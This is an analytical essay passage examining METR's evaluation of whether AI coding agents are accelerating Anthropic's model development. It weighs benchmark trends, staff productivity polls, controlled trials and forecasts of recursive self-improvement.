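Outsiders can check little of this, so the public has to rely on METR's judgement. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

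### The evidence from public models

Public models alone don't clearly show a lasting acceleration. The best public ECI score has risen at about the same rate since September 2024. Even thezvi, a commentator convinced by METR's findings, concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could see one jump at Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise no change of pace.

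A single jump and a lasting increase in the rate of progress can look similar at first. Suppose an index normally rises by one point a month. With a single jump of six points, it would rise by 18 points in the first year, 1.5 times the usual amount, but by only 12 in the second. If the rate had doubled permanently, the index would rise by 24 points in both years.

The scores of three unreleased models made a lasting change look more plausible to METR than a single jump. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the models' training runs finished between July and October 2026. Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher than the earlier estimate of 1.7, from Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, because it includes the newer models. But METR did not try the models itself, and Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated,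 so this important part of the trend is hard to verify.

The acceleration also shrank to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case its own trend could be the better guide. Anthropic's progress may also have been unusually slow before October 2025, so part of the later acceleration could be the company catching up with its rivals.

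### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If Anthropic now progresses at twice its old rate, AI would account for 0.8 of the extra 1.0, and the company would progress at 1.2 times its old rate without AI. AI would therefore be making progress about 1.7 times as fast (2/1.2). The table above shows the same speedup when half the work is coding and agents make that half five times as fast.

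Anthropic's staff reported much larger gains. In informal Slack polls, their average estimate was that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. That doesn't necessarily contradict METR's figure. If staff did 44% of their work 12 times as fast and the other 56% at the same speed as before, perhaps because training runs can't be sped up, they would work 1.7 times as fast overall.

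Still, there are good reasons to doubt the 12, and METR itself treats the polls as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and concluded that it provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and such questions are hard to answer accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

Controlled measurements show far smaller gains, though for older tools. In February, METR (2026) reported a follow-up to its trial with open-source developers. Developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). In other words, they worked about 1.2 and 1.04 times as fast. The true gain could be much larger, because the experiment missed some of the developers and tasks for which AI may help most.

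In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd concludes that AI's help was probably also too small to explain Mythos Preview. He was sceptical of a survey in which Anthropic's researchers reported that the model made them four times as productive, compared with a median of two for Opus 4.6. His conclusion is compatible with METR's, because METR thinks causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025, and its 80% figure refers to October 2026. Anthropic also credited its human researchers with the gains it could identify behind Mythos Preview.

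One researcher at Anthropic told METR that hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. Rodriguez argues that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the speed-up but cannot explain why it has lasted. The argument is convincing for a single breakthrough but less so for hiring, since new researchers keep working after the first few months. METR saw headcount data that might settle the question, but outsiders have not seen it.

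AI still mostly assists people instead of replacing them. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's finding that AI cannot yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of model training. Staff did describe early signs of such contributions. Similarly, at OpenAI, agents do much of the engineering while people set the research priorities.

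### Faster progress on which tasks

Anthropic's index covers mainly tasks that are easy to check, which METR lists as one reason it may have overestimated the acceleration. Chan and Huamani explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the faster progress may be limited to tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and may not extend to "messy" tasks that are harder to define. If the index contained only checkable tasks, it would show the same 1.9 regardless of how progress on judgement tasks had changed.

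The error could also be in the other direction. METR saw signs that the index has sometimes understated the growth of AI's real-world effects. But larger effects don't necessarily mean better judgement, because an agent can also become much more useful by making fewer coding errors.

METR's study is moderate evidence that coding agents now speed up AI development, at least at one company. It provides very little evidence on whether the resulting gains are general or limited to checkable tasks, and it doesn't rule out that the agents' own jump in skill was confined to software.

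### Forecasts that start from coding

Some forecasters expect the acceleration to continue. Cotra writes that if it compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year. Extrapolating similarly, thezvi thinks full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away and that the current speed-up is several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's data on AI-led research. If that trend held, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, and AI might do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

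Whether acceleration compounds depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose progress comes in equal steps, the first step takes a year, and each step makes research 1.5 times as fast. The steps would take 12, 8, 5.3, 3.6 months and so on, and any number of them would fit into three years. Now suppose each step also requires 1.6 times as much research as the one before, because researchers find the easy improvements first. The steps would then take 12, 12.8 and 13.7 months, so progress would slow down even though AI helped more every time.

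The feedback can sustain itself only if each step speeds up research by more than it adds to the difficulty. More staff and computing power can make up for a shortfall, but then AI is not sustaining the acceleration alone. A single measurement could show a twofold speed-up whether or not the feedback sustains itself. METR found no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. However, its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it is not confident in this conclusion.

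Coding's share of the work also limits the speedup. If agents speed up only coding, and coding is half the work, research can go at most twice as fast. For research to go faster than that, AI must also get better at choosing experiments and interpreting the results, or find ways to do without some of the training runs. OpenAI's agents are still weak at this kind of judgement, and Naam's comparison suggests that benchmarks overstate what agents achieve in real research.

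How much a forecast depends on coding also varies with what it predicts. Coding trends are directly relevant to when AI will write nearly all the software for AI research. They are much less informative about when AI will match professionals in nearly every occupation that does not require physical work, because those occupations include management, teaching and law. Automated research might eventually produce AI that masters those occupations too, but a forecaster who relies on this has to estimate how long it would take. Neither Anthropic's index nor METR's set of tasks, which the AI Futures Project favours for extrapolation, measures progress in most of these occupations.
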